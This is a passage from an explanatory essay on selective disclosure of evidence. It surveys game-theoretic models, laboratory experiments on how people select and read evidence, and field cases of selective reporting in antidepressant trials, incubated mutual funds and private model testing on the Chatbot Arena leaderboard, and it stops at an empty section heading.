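All these equilibria require the evaluator to sometimes treat a pass and a fail alike. Farina and colleagues ruled this out in their single-round model by requiring a better display to earn a better response. If the evaluator always treated a pass as better than a fail, both kinds of agent would show every pass they could, and the evaluator could eventually tell them apart by their pass rates of 84% and 64%. Whether an endless record reveals ability therefore depends partly on how the evaluator responds to passes and fails.

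### Either learning or almost unrestricted manipulation

Bird and Frug generalise the condition to any finite number of ability levels and any fixed rule about what the agent may report. If no long-run pattern of reports could come from agents at two different levels, the evaluator eventually learns the agent's ability, whatever the agent does. They call this the manipulation-proof law of large numbers.

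If all ability levels share more than one pattern, the agent can use the shared patterns as labels to produce almost any long-run distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. At 60% accuracy, for example, able and weak agents can both show passes 45% or 55% of the time. Suppose that 30% of agents are able, that all of them and three in seven weak agents choose 55%, and that the remaining weak agents choose 45%. A rate of 55% then implies a 0.50 probability of high ability, and a rate of 45% implies zero. The agent thus achieves the prosecutor's outcome with an endless series of genuine results.

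This second half of the result covers what agents could do, whether or not they would choose to do it. In the example, the weak agents at 45% would rather be at 55%, so they would need some way to commit to staying at 45%.

With more than two levels of ability, an agent may be able to hide only part of the truth. Suppose agents of low, medium and high ability pass 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and each chooses one of every two results to show. The medium agent can show the same pass rate as either of the others, but the low and high agents cannot show the same rate as each other.

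Reports with more than two possible values can give the evaluator more information. In another example, the agent takes three measurements each period, each −2, 0 or 2, drops one and reports the average of the other two. At one particular accuracy, an able agent that always drops its highest measurement has the same long-run average as a weak agent that always drops its lowest. An evaluator could not tell these agents apart from the long-run average alone, but could do so by counting how often each reported value appeared.

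### An agent that starts out ignorant

Bird and Frug also consider an agent who at first knows no more than the evaluator. In their example, a politician wants to find out whether a green or a blue reform is right, and a civil servant who dislikes both wants to keep the politician unsure. Each period, the civil servant sees two results and must report one. Each result points to the right reform 60% of the time.

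At first, the civil servant cannot make the reports uninformative. Both results are green 36% of the time if green is right and 16% of the time if blue is right, and in either case the civil servant has to report green. To cancel this gap of 20 percentage points, the civil servant would have to report green in mixed periods more often when blue is right than when green is right, but they don't yet know which is right.

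The civil servant can learn this by reporting one result at random each period and remembering the other. After seven periods, there is a 71% chance that most of the unreported results point to the right reform. In mixed periods, which make up 48% of the total, the civil servant can now report whichever result contradicts their own belief. They then report green from a mixed pair in 34% of all periods if blue is right and 14% if green is right. This gap of just over 20 points is enough to cancel the first gap.

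The politician learns nothing further. Seven random results can make them at most 94.5% sure, so a politician who requires 95% never acts. At 80% accuracy, the civil servant cannot stop the politician from learning, however long they wait. The cutoff is still 71%, but accuracy must now be strictly below it.

### Evidence passed down the generations

A record sometimes passes through many people before it reaches the person who uses it. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of agents, each of whom evaluates the previous agent's evidence. The hidden quantity is a fixed fact about the world, such as whether hard work is rewarded.

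Each agent receives one new verifiable signal about this fact and, with probability δ, whatever signals the previous agent passed on. The agent decides how hard to work and which signals to pass on. Each agent wants the next one to believe that hard work is worthwhile, much as a parent wants a child to study.

More reliable communication makes the agents more selective. Antić and Pei prove that once δ is close enough to 1, agents pass on only the most favourable kind of signal. In Dye's model, by contrast, an agent that is more likely to have evidence hides less of it.

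The difference arises because the next agent doesn't know how many signals have arrived since communication last failed. Bad signals may have come before the first good one, between any two good ones, or after the last. Each extra good signal therefore adds one more gap where bad signals may be missing. When messages rarely fail, chains last longer and more bad signals are missing from the gaps.

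The urn grades show the effect. If agents pass on As and Bs, each extra B multiplies the odds that work pays by

1.25 × (1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.3δ)

The first factor is the B's own likelihood ratio, and the fraction is the effect of the extra gap. The product exceeds 1 only if δ is below about 43%. At δ = 90% it is 0.63, so a B lowers the odds and agents leave it out. When agents pass on only As, an A still raises the odds, but by a factor of only 1.69 instead of 4.5.

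Antić and Pei find that agents still receive more information overall as δ rises, at least in the most informative equilibrium in which every agent uses the same cutoff. But in the urn example, agents never come close to certainty. At δ = 99%, an agent inherits an average of about 45 As if work is worthwhile and 10 if it isn't. The best guess from the number of As is right only about 75% of the time, because a large number may just come from an unusually long chain. Raising δ further hardly improves this accuracy.

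The main result covers equilibria in which beliefs improve when a better signal replaces a worse one, or in which agents pass on everything above some cutoff. Without such conditions, agents in some equilibria pass on Bs and hide As, because the next agent would be suspicious of an A. The model also assumes that agents care only about the next agent's effort, not that of later agents.

### Changing ability and changing rules

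A long record is less useful if ability changes, because old results go out of date. Suppose an agent alternates between high and low ability and stays at each level for five years on average. If it is known to have high ability today, it has a 72% chance of having high ability two years from now and a 57% chance five years from now.

*Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models an agent who receives a single piece of evidence about a changing state and decides when to show it. If the evidence has no date, the agent may hold back good news and present it later as fresh. If it has a date, the agent shows good news at once and bad news only when it is old enough to do no harm. An evaluator of an agent whose ability changes therefore needs to know when each result was produced.

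The evaluator may also need to know the rule that decides which results appear. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) studies people who learn from a selective record of earlier decisions. If a website mechanically displays 80% of purchases and 20% of decisions not to buy, a visitor who knows these rates and sees 400 purchases and 100 decisions not to buy can divide by the rates and infer that there were 500 of each.

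Zhao proves that arbitrarily small errors about which results get recorded can prevent people from ever learning the truth. If people believe that the record includes every purchase when it misses a few, they will take each missing entry as a definite refusal to buy, and they will keep making this mistake however long the record grows. By contrast, in Bird and Frug's symmetric case with 80% accuracy, an evaluator can judge ability by comparing the long-run pass rate with 50%, without knowing whether the agent chose from one, two or three results.

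This comparison works only if the agent must show something every period. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that can cheaply erase evidence of low quality, and whose customers see neither how much it has erased nor how old it is. An honest firm always supplies high quality and erases nothing, so it can stand out only by the length of its clean record. Customers who expect honest firms to have long records distrust firms with short ones, so a new firm needs a long time to earn their trust. If firms last long enough, a firm that is willing to cheat earns on average little more than it would if customers never trusted it. Because the firm chooses its quality each period, customers are trying to learn whether it is honest, not how able it is.

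## How people select and read evidence in experiments

The models in the earlier sections mostly assume that agents show the evidence that serves them best and that evaluators draw the correct conclusion from it. Researchers can test both assumptions in a laboratory, where they know every result an agent had, including those the agent withheld.

The urns and letter grades in earlier examples come from such a test. Farina and colleagues recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University in 2023. Half played agents and half played evaluators, and each kept the same role for 30 rounds. Each round went as follows.

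1. The computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Red stood for high ability and yellow for low, although the instructions spoke only of urns and balls.
2. The agent saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D, and showed the evaluator up to K of them.
3. The evaluator guessed the probability that the urn was red.
4. Both players saw the colour, all the balls the agent had held and the points they had earned. Then they moved on to new partners.

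The agent earned one point for each percentage point of the guess, whatever the colour. The evaluator's chance of winning a prize rose with the accuracy of the guess, under a rule that rewarded stating an honest belief. Each participant played with only one combination of K (1 or 3) and N (equal to K, 10 or 50). The results below come from the last 15 rounds, after the players had had time to learn the game.

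### What the agents showed

To compare displays, Farina and colleagues gave an A four points, a B three, a C two, and a D or an empty place one. Balls picked at random would average 2.5. The predictions in the table assume that agents show their best K balls. These predictions are based on the balls participants actually drew, so they differ slightly from the theoretical values given earlier.

| K | N | Average grade, predicted | Average grade, observed | Informativeness, predicted | Informativeness of displays | Informativeness of guesses |
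|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.57 | 2.31 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.83 | 3.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 4.00 | 3.61 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.52 | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 3.98 | 3.54 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The informativeness of displays is how much an ideal evaluator who knew how these agents behaved could have learned from the displays. The last column uses the evaluators' actual guesses.

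Agents clearly selected their evidence. Across all six versions, 24% of agents made choices consistent with the theory in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56% did so in at least 80% of those rounds. As N grew, agents also switched from hiding results to choosing among them. When N equalled K, they filled about two-thirds of the places. The theory predicts at least 73%, because leaving out any result other than a D lowers the evaluator's guess. When agents had ten or fifty balls, they filled at least 95% of the places.

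### Agents who declined to mislead

A single ball chosen from fifty should have given the evaluator almost no information, but it was about as informative as one chosen from ten. To find out why, Farina and colleagues compared the grades each agent showed with the best grades that agent could have shown, separately for red and yellow urns, and used an algorithm to sort the agents into three groups.

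Most agents showed their best balls whatever the colour of the urn, 58% when they chose three balls from ten and 71% when they chose three from fifty. A smaller group, 9% and 17% respectively, showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow, often showing their worst. Farina and colleagues call these agents *deception-averse*. They could not lie, since every ball was real, but they seemed unwilling to mislead with real balls. The third group's behaviour varied, and in the ten-ball version it fell between that of the other two.

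A few such agents can change what a display means. Suppose one agent in six never shows an A when ability is low, and all the others always show one. An A then implies a 0.55 probability of high ability instead of 0.50, and any other grade proves that ability is low. Informativeness rises from zero to 0.30.

Agents who were reluctant to mislead earned less. When agents chose three balls from ten, the deception-averse group earned 32 points a round and the selective group 60, a difference of about 34 cents. With three from fifty, they earned 51 and 65. The deception-averse groups were small, about three people out of 33 in the first case and six out of 35 in the second, so the exact percentages mean little. But similar behaviour appeared in all six versions and persisted when the sorting method changed. The motive is harder to establish, because a player who thought the aim was to help the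 evaluator guess correctly would have behaved in the same way, although the points shown on the screen after every round should have corrected that mistake.

Earlier disclosure experiments could hardly have detected this reluctance. In most of them, the evidence reveals ability exactly and the theory predicts that agents will show everything, so agents can depart from the theory only by showing too little. Experiments on cheap talk, where agents can say anything, tend to find that people reveal more than the theory predicts, which researchers have attributed to a dislike of lying. The urn experiment produced both departures, with some agents hiding poor results and others passing up good results that would have misled. When N equalled K, some low-ability agents hid good balls, so forcing everyone to show everything would have removed some information.

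### How evaluators read the displays

Evaluators understood that they should be more doubtful when the agent had more balls (a larger N). After a single A, they guessed 0.82 on average when the agent had one ball and 0.64 when it had fifty.

If every agent had selected evidence as the theory predicts, the right answer in the second case would have been 0.50. But the deception-averse agents had made an A stronger evidence, so Farina and colleagues used a different benchmark. For each display, they counted how often the urn had really been red when agents sent it. If 55 out of 100 such displays came from red urns, the best guess was 0.55. They therefore judged evaluators by how the agents actually behaved, not by how perfectly selfish agents would have behaved.

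The regression that Farina and colleagues fitted to these benchmarks implies a best guess of about 0.55 for an A chosen from fifty, so evaluators made roughly two-thirds of the correction they needed. They also corrected too little in other conditions. For displays of three balls with the same average grade, their guesses were 28 points lower (out of 100) when N was 50 than when it was 3, but should have been 43 points lower. They came closest to the right correction with three balls from ten, where they lowered their guesses by 25 points instead of 31.

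As a result, evaluators failed to use much of the extra information in the displays. When agents chose three balls from fifty, an ideal evaluator could have achieved an informativeness of 0.39. The real evaluators achieved 0.15, less than the 0.22 that the theory predicts when evaluators reason correctly about fully selfish agents.

### Selection compared with silence

Farina and colleagues could also compare people's mistakes about selected results with their mistakes about missing ones. The table shows how far guesses exceeded the benchmark on average, in points out of 100.

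| What the evaluator saw | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All places filled, nothing left out (N = K) | 5.0 | −3.3 |
| All places empty (N = K) | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| All places filled from ten balls | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| All places filled from fifty balls | 10.1 | 11.3 |

Evaluators overrated silence and selected results by similar amounts, except when agents chose three balls from ten, where the error was small and could have been due to chance. But they encountered silence much less often. With one ball and one place, a third of displays were empty, so silence added about 3.4 points to the average error per round. With fifty balls, almost every display showed selected results, and the average error was 10 points. Farina and colleagues conclude that selection therefore causes more error overall.

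The conclusion holds clearly when agents show one ball, and when they choose three from fifty. It is weaker when they choose three from ten, where the average error was 5.3 points, almost the same as the 5.2 when agents had only three balls. In that case, the gap appears only when comparing displays with the same average grade. Selection may also explain only part of the errors in the K = 1 column, because evaluators overrated even a single unselected ball by 5 points.

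Farina and colleagues suggest that both mistakes occur because some evaluators reason correctly while others take whatever they see at face value and draw no conclusion from silence. The average guess of 0.64 would result if a third of evaluators answered 0.82 and the rest answered 0.55. In that case, "partial correction" would be a better description of the group than of any individual evaluator.

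### Silence about one number or two

Most earlier experiments studied only whether agents stayed silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave each agent a single secret number to show or withhold. Agents showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many evaluators were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, and agents predicted the evaluators' guesses accurately on average. Agents with low numbers therefore had good reason to withhold them.

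In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) had 120 University of Maryland students play a variant of this game for 50 rounds without feedback. In half of the sample, agents held one number from 1 to 5. In the other half, they held two and could show both, one or neither. The evaluator guessed each number and earned more for accuracy, while the agent earned more for high guesses. Farina and Leccese expected that when an agent showed only one of two numbers, evaluators would wonder about the hidden one.

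| Secret number | Shown when agents held one number | Shown when agents held two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 92% | 91% |
| 5 | 95% | 93% |

If unravelling had been complete, agents would have shown every number except perhaps the 1s. In the one-number case, it was far from complete. Evaluators' guesses about a hidden number averaged 2.25, but the hidden numbers actually averaged 1.79.

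Agents with two numbers showed low ones (1s and 2s) twice as often, 33.4% of the time instead of 16.5%. They did so because they expected the evaluator to guess lower for a hidden number if they had shown the other one. On average, they predicted a guess of 1.75 in that case and 1.97 if they had hidden both.

Contrary to the agents' fears, the evaluators' average guess about a hidden number rose to 2.58, and they were no more suspicious when they could see the other number. When an agent showed just one of its numbers, the hidden one was no higher than the visible one 87% of the time, but evaluators still thought there was a fair chance that it was higher. Farina and Leccese conclude that evaluators treated the two decisions as unrelated, even though the same agent had made both. On average, agents who showed a 2 would have done better to hide it.

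Each version had only 30 evaluators, so the rise from 2.25 to 2.58 may not be reliable. But the evidence is against the idea that seeing a gap is enough to make evaluators suspicious. If it isn't, employers would learn little from noticing that an applicant described one job in detail and skipped another.

### Selected and unselected evidence

Selection can also happen before the result is known, as with the researcher who chose between Milan and Copenhagen. In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) tested a simplified version of the model behind that example, which is by Di Tillio and colleagues. They compared the same evaluators when they saw selected evidence and when they saw unselected evidence.

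In the experiment described in the study's 2019 draft, each of two bins held 50 balls, either all red or all blue with equal probability, and a project was worth one point per red ball. The agent opened one bin in front of the evaluator, who then either accepted the project or kept a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. The agent always wanted acceptance. In the first 30 rounds the agent knew nothing about the bins. In the next 30 it secretly learned the colour of one bin before choosing which to open.

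An agent who wants acceptance should open the bin it knows about if that bin is red, and otherwise open the other one. The 18 agents did this 84% of the time. When an agent selects this way, a good result counts for less, as in the Milan example. The selection lowers the project's expected value after a red bin from 75 points to 67. After a blue bin, it lowers the value from 25 points to zero, because the agent shows blue only when both bins are blue.

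In each row of the next table, an evaluator who reasoned correctly would always accept unselected evidence and, if agents always selected, would never accept selected evidence. Besides the 18 evaluators who faced people, another 18 faced robots programmed to select every time.

| Bin shown and sure payment | People, unselected | People, selected | Robots, unselected | Robots, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
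| Blue, 10 points | 60% | 43% | 88% | 37% |
| Red, 70 points | 51% | 46% | 65% | 46% |

*Share of projects that evaluators accepted*

Evaluators again adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. Some of their apparent mistakes with human agents were reasonable gambles. These agents failed to select 16% of the time, which raised the expected value of a project after a blue bin from zero to about 12 points, more than the sure 10 points evaluators gave up by accepting it. With robot agents, a blue bin meant the project was certainly worthless, but evaluators still gave up the 10 points for it in 37% of cases.

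Degan and colleagues nevertheless found that evaluators can gain from selection, as the theory predicts, because they learn more from a blue bin when the agent was looking for a red one. The theory also predicts that selection will sometimes hurt agents, but in some of those cases it did not. Since all participants saw unselected evidence first, practice may explain part of the difference between the two halves of the experiment.

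### Results that never come to mind

An evaluator who is misled by selected results may be misjudging the agent's motives or not thinking about the missing results. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed the motives by having a computer choose what participants saw, following a rule they had to understand before they could start.

Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had chosen. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three, and it hid the rest.

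In one round, most participants saw 150 and guessed "above". The computer then showed 110, 130 and 70, and hid two numbers that had to be below 100. Each hidden number had an expected value of 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 100. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 115. The median answer was 110.

A control group of 38 people saw the same information, except that the screen showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Their median answer in that round was 100. Enke scored neglect from 0 (the correct answer) to 1 (the average of the visible numbers). Over eight tasks, the 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group.

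When Enke classified participants by the rule that best fitted their answers, 60% either reasoned correctly or ignored the hidden numbers altogether, and few settled on a compromise between the two. This supports the mixture of careful and naive evaluators that Farina and colleagues propose, although Enke's participants were not facing an opponent.

Further versions of the task suggest that participants often never thought of the hidden numbers. Many ignored them even when the computer hid numbers at random, which left no selection to correct for. Neglect also rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, although working out the hidden ones was no harder. A short on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half. The reminder should have had little effect if people had merely found the correction too difficult.

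### Students, urns and feedback

All the participants whose backgrounds are described here were students or volunteers at university laboratories, playing for modest sums. Professional evaluators have more experience and more at stake, but they are also busier, and Enke's results suggest that mental load makes neglect worse, so it is unclear whether they would show more or less of it. Farina and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades which found that businesses, like the participants who reported results, withhold unfavourable ones.

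The urns make the evaluator's task unusually clear because everyone knows exactly how likely each grade is at each level of ability. Farina and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a second experiment with more levels of ability and only two grades, so the findings do not depend on one set of urns. The reluctance to mislead is the finding least certain to carry over to real hiring. A job is worth far more than 34 cents, which should weaken that reluctance, but dealing with a real employer instead of an anonymous partner might strengthen it. The agents also knew the colour of the urn, whereas a designer who sincerely believes in their own talent can pick the best three pieces out of thirty without feeling that they are misleading anyone.

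Farina and colleagues told every evaluator the value of N, but an employer usually has to think to ask for it. Enke's participants also knew how many numbers there were, and many still ignored the hidden ones, so evaluators who have to work out N for themselves will probably correct less for hidden results. However, Farina and Leccese cite two older experiments in which the agent might have had nothing to show, as in Dye's model, and describe the behaviour in both as broadly in line with the theory.

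After every round, evaluators in the urn experiment saw each ball the agent had left out, feedback that people almost never get with a job application or an advertisement. In many versions, evaluators became more sceptical as the session went on, while agents became more selective. Feedback also helped in the experiment on silence by Jin and colleagues, where, according to Farina and Leccese, disclosure came close to complete when players received feedback and also switched between the two roles. It did not help in Enke's experiment. After each of three practice rounds, participants there learned the true average and what they would have earned, but they later showed as much neglect as people without that practice. Even with full feedback, evaluators in the urn experiment overrated selected results after 15 rounds of practice. People who never find out what an agent left out have less chance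 to learn, and are likely to overrate such results by more.

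## Selective reporting in drug trials, investment funds and AI leaderboards

In a few fields outside the laboratory, researchers have recovered, or at least counted, the results that agents left out, so they can compare what the evaluator saw with the full set of results the agent had. The table describes four such cases in the terms used so far.

| | Antidepressant trials | New investment funds | Fund advertisements | AI leaderboard |
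|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Drug company | Fund company | Fund company | AI developer |
| Evaluator | Doctor reading journals | Investor choosing a fund | Reader of the advertisement | User of the ranking |
| N | 74 trials of 12 drugs | 227 funds run in private | All the company's funds | 27 versions, in Meta's case |
| K | No limit (51 published) | No limit (172 opened) | What fits in the advertisement | 1, the model released |
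| Did the evaluator know N? | No, but the regulator did | No | Could look it up | No |

In the drug trials and the new funds, the agent could have shown every result, so these are cases of concealment. But the evaluator saw no gaps where the hidden results should have been, because a journal or a list of funds does not show how many results are missing.

### Two records of the same drug trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. For each trial, it must state in advance which outcome will determine success, and later report that outcome. But doctors mostly read about trials in medical journals, and some trials may never appear there.

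*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
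| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The published reports showed positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), but only 38 of the full 74 trials (51%) were actually positive.

This comes close to Shin's sanitization strategy, in which a manager reports every success and no failures. A reader who knew there were 74 trials and counted the 23 missing ones as failures would have been wrong about only one of them. But that reader would still have put the success rate at 65%, because 11 unsuccessful trials appeared in the journals as successes.

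In those 11 articles, the researchers highlighted a good result instead of the outcome they had named in advance. Nine articles left out the planned outcome, and two gave it less prominence. An article has room for only one headline result, so this was selection in the strict sense, with K = 1 and N = the number of outcomes the researchers could have highlighted.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much the two practices inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. They measured benefit by *effect size*, the difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, in standard deviations.

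| Trials and source | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| All trials, FDA figures | 0.31 |
| Unpublished trials, FDA figures | 0.15 |
| Published trials, FDA figures | 0.37 |
| Published trials, journal figures | 0.41 |

Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the total inflation of 0.10, and favourable reporting of the published trials for the other 0.04. If outcomes are normally distributed, an effect size of 0.41 means that the average patient on the drug does better than 66% of patients on a placebo, compared with 62% for an effect size of 0.31. Effect sizes were inflated by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

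The unpublished trials were almost as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, so small size alone does not explain why they went unpublished. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit these trials or editors had rejected them. If editors rejected them, journals did some of the selecting, but doctors would have been misled just as much.

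The FDA had the full record when it approved all 12 drugs, and the average effect in its files is clearly above zero, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

### Newer antidepressants

In a 2022 follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15 trials, seven appeared as unsuccessful and six did not appear. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article, which pooled their data, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and highlighted a positive result.

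Journals therefore openly reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials, up from 11% for the older drugs (8% by the 2008 paper's count). If we count the two pooled trials as apparent successes, a reader of the journals would have seen success in 17 of 24 trials, or 71%, when the true rate was 50%.

The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. But the newer drugs also had smaller effects, 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, so the proportional inflation fell only from 32% to 21%.

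All of it came from two of the four drugs. For vilazodone, one of the two, five unsuccessful trials never appeared in journals. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals but 0.16 in the files. For the two newest drugs, journals published every trial with the same verdict the FDA had reached. With so few drugs, a change of practice at one or two companies could explain much of the improvement.

The result also depends on which doses the analysis includes. When Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both sources gave 0.33, with no inflation. However, the FDA approves doses largely because they did well in trials, so this restriction leaves out many of the results that a company would have had reason to hide.

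Laws and journal policies requiring companies to register their trials came in after the first group of drugs and before the second, but Turner and colleagues point out that lawsuits and bad publicity may have changed companies' behaviour even without these rules.

### Funds that start in private

Some investment companies start several funds with their own money and run them privately for a few years. They then open some of the funds to the public and close the others, a practice called *incubation*. During the private period, a fund has no ticker symbol and is often missing from the databases investors consult. If it opens to the public, its private returns become its track record.

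In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk. Once open to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds, but their performance advantage disappeared. The later returns are a fair test, like the fresh exam in the earlier example of the student who practised ten topics.

Between 1996 and 2005, companies incubated almost a quarter of the new funds that Evans studied, according to Darden School of Business' *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, an article about his research. One company started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance after it opened to the public was mediocre.

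The obvious explanation is that companies kept their lucky funds and closed the unlucky ones. Evans could check this because US rules require companies to keep records of closed funds in their regulatory filings. His figures are in an earlier working paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009). The last row of the table is the weighted average of the other two.

| Incubated funds | Number | Raw return per month | Return above similar funds per month |
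|---|---|---|---|
| Opened to the public | 172 | 1.31% | 0.30% |
| Closed | 55 | 0.18% | −0.01% |
| All | 227 | 1.04% | 0.23% |

Companies clearly chose which funds to open based on raw returns, which differed by more than 13% a year between opened and closed funds. But they opened three-quarters of their funds, which is mild selection compared with picking the best of ten. Including the closed funds lowers the average advantage over similar funds only from 0.30% to 0.23% a month. If selection explained the whole advantage, the average should have fallen to about zero.

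These averages are rough because monthly returns varied widely, and the difference between 0.30% and −0.01% is not statistically significant. Evans also looked for closed funds only at companies that had opened at least one incubated fund, so the list may be incomplete. Even so, something besides selection probably helped the incubated funds. *Star Creation*, a law review article, describes how some companies subsidized their incubated funds until the funds opened. The Darden article adds that a private fund does not have to handle investors moving money in and out. Early returns that came from such advantages are genuine, but they are no more useful for predicting later returns than those that came from selection.

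Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds companies opened had done worse than other funds during incubation. Companies tended to open these funds in categories that were attracting a lot of money, where a fund could earn fees without an impressive record.

Selection also misled researchers who used fund databases, because the databases included private returns only for the funds that survived. According to the Darden School of Business article, this overstated risk-adjusted returns by 0.84%. Evans found that excluding a fund's returns from before it had a ticker symbol removes the bias.

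### Advertising the better funds

Fund companies can also choose which of their open funds to advertise. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and the 100th percentile.

In an experiment, Koehler and Mercer found that readers treated the advertised returns as typical of the company's funds, unless the advertisement made the selection clear. Financial professionals made the same mistake as novices, so inexperience alone does not explain the students' errors in the urn experiments.

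A second experiment used a large, well-known company. Reminding people of the wider set of funds was enough to correct the error, although people also differed in how well they reasoned about statistics. Koehler and Mercer conclude that readers understand selection but tend not to think about the results they cannot see. Enke reached a similar conclusion with hidden numbers.

### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

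Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads its rival by 20 points should win about 53% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

Developers can also test unreleased models there under anonymous labels. They see the scores privately, and only the models they release appear in the public ranking. A developer can therefore test many versions and release the one that scores best.

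In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used a sample of Arena votes collected between January and March 2025 to count the private model versions each developer was testing. Meta had 27 in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The conference version of the paper adds that Meta made one of its 27 versions public, and that it ranked second.

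Singh and colleagues could count the hidden results but couldn't see the scores, so they had to find other ways to estimate the benefit of choosing among versions.

One was a simulation. The paper's summary of findings reports that picking the best of 10 versions raised the expected score by about 100 points, while its main text reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. These figures imply very different amounts of variation between scores. The best of 10 normally distributed scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of only about 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because the size of the gain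 depends on that choice.

The other was a live test in which Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked strong in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

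Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few votes. Their interest is a reason to check their claims, but Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply. Arena also had an interest, because it was defending its own policy.

The two sides disagree more about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions. Arena says that it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as Arena has capacity for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even if the rules are the same for everyone, a developer that tests several versions can outrank a stronger rival that tests only one, as another simulation in the paper shows.

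### Luck in the votes and differences between models

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer who tests many versions and keeps the best score benefits from that noise.

The live test gives a rough idea of how much picking the best score inflates it. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, luck in the votes has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. Arena estimates that picking the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points. That implies a smaller standard deviation of about 5 points, as expected with more votes. Both estimates are far below 100 points, but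 21 points could move a model up several places where scores are close together.

Versions that really differ are another matter. Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, and that users benefit when they release it. Suppose the true scores of the versions vary with a standard deviation of τ, luck varies with a standard deviation of σ, and both are normally distributed. The best of 27 versions then scores about 2√(τ² + σ²) above the average version, and the real share of that lead is

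τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 10 points, the winner scores about 28 points above average, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. With four times as many votes, σ falls to 5, and the winner's lead over the average shrinks to about 22 points, but the real part grows to about 18.

A model can make real gains on Arena without improving elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that private testing also gives developers more of Arena's questions, which they can use for training. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% with no Arena data, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not measure a gain on Arena itself.

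The votes for Meta's high-ranking model were genuine, but they were evidence about a different model from the one that people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) on his blog, Arena said that the high-ranking model was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena promised to test the publicly available version separately.

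### What Arena changed

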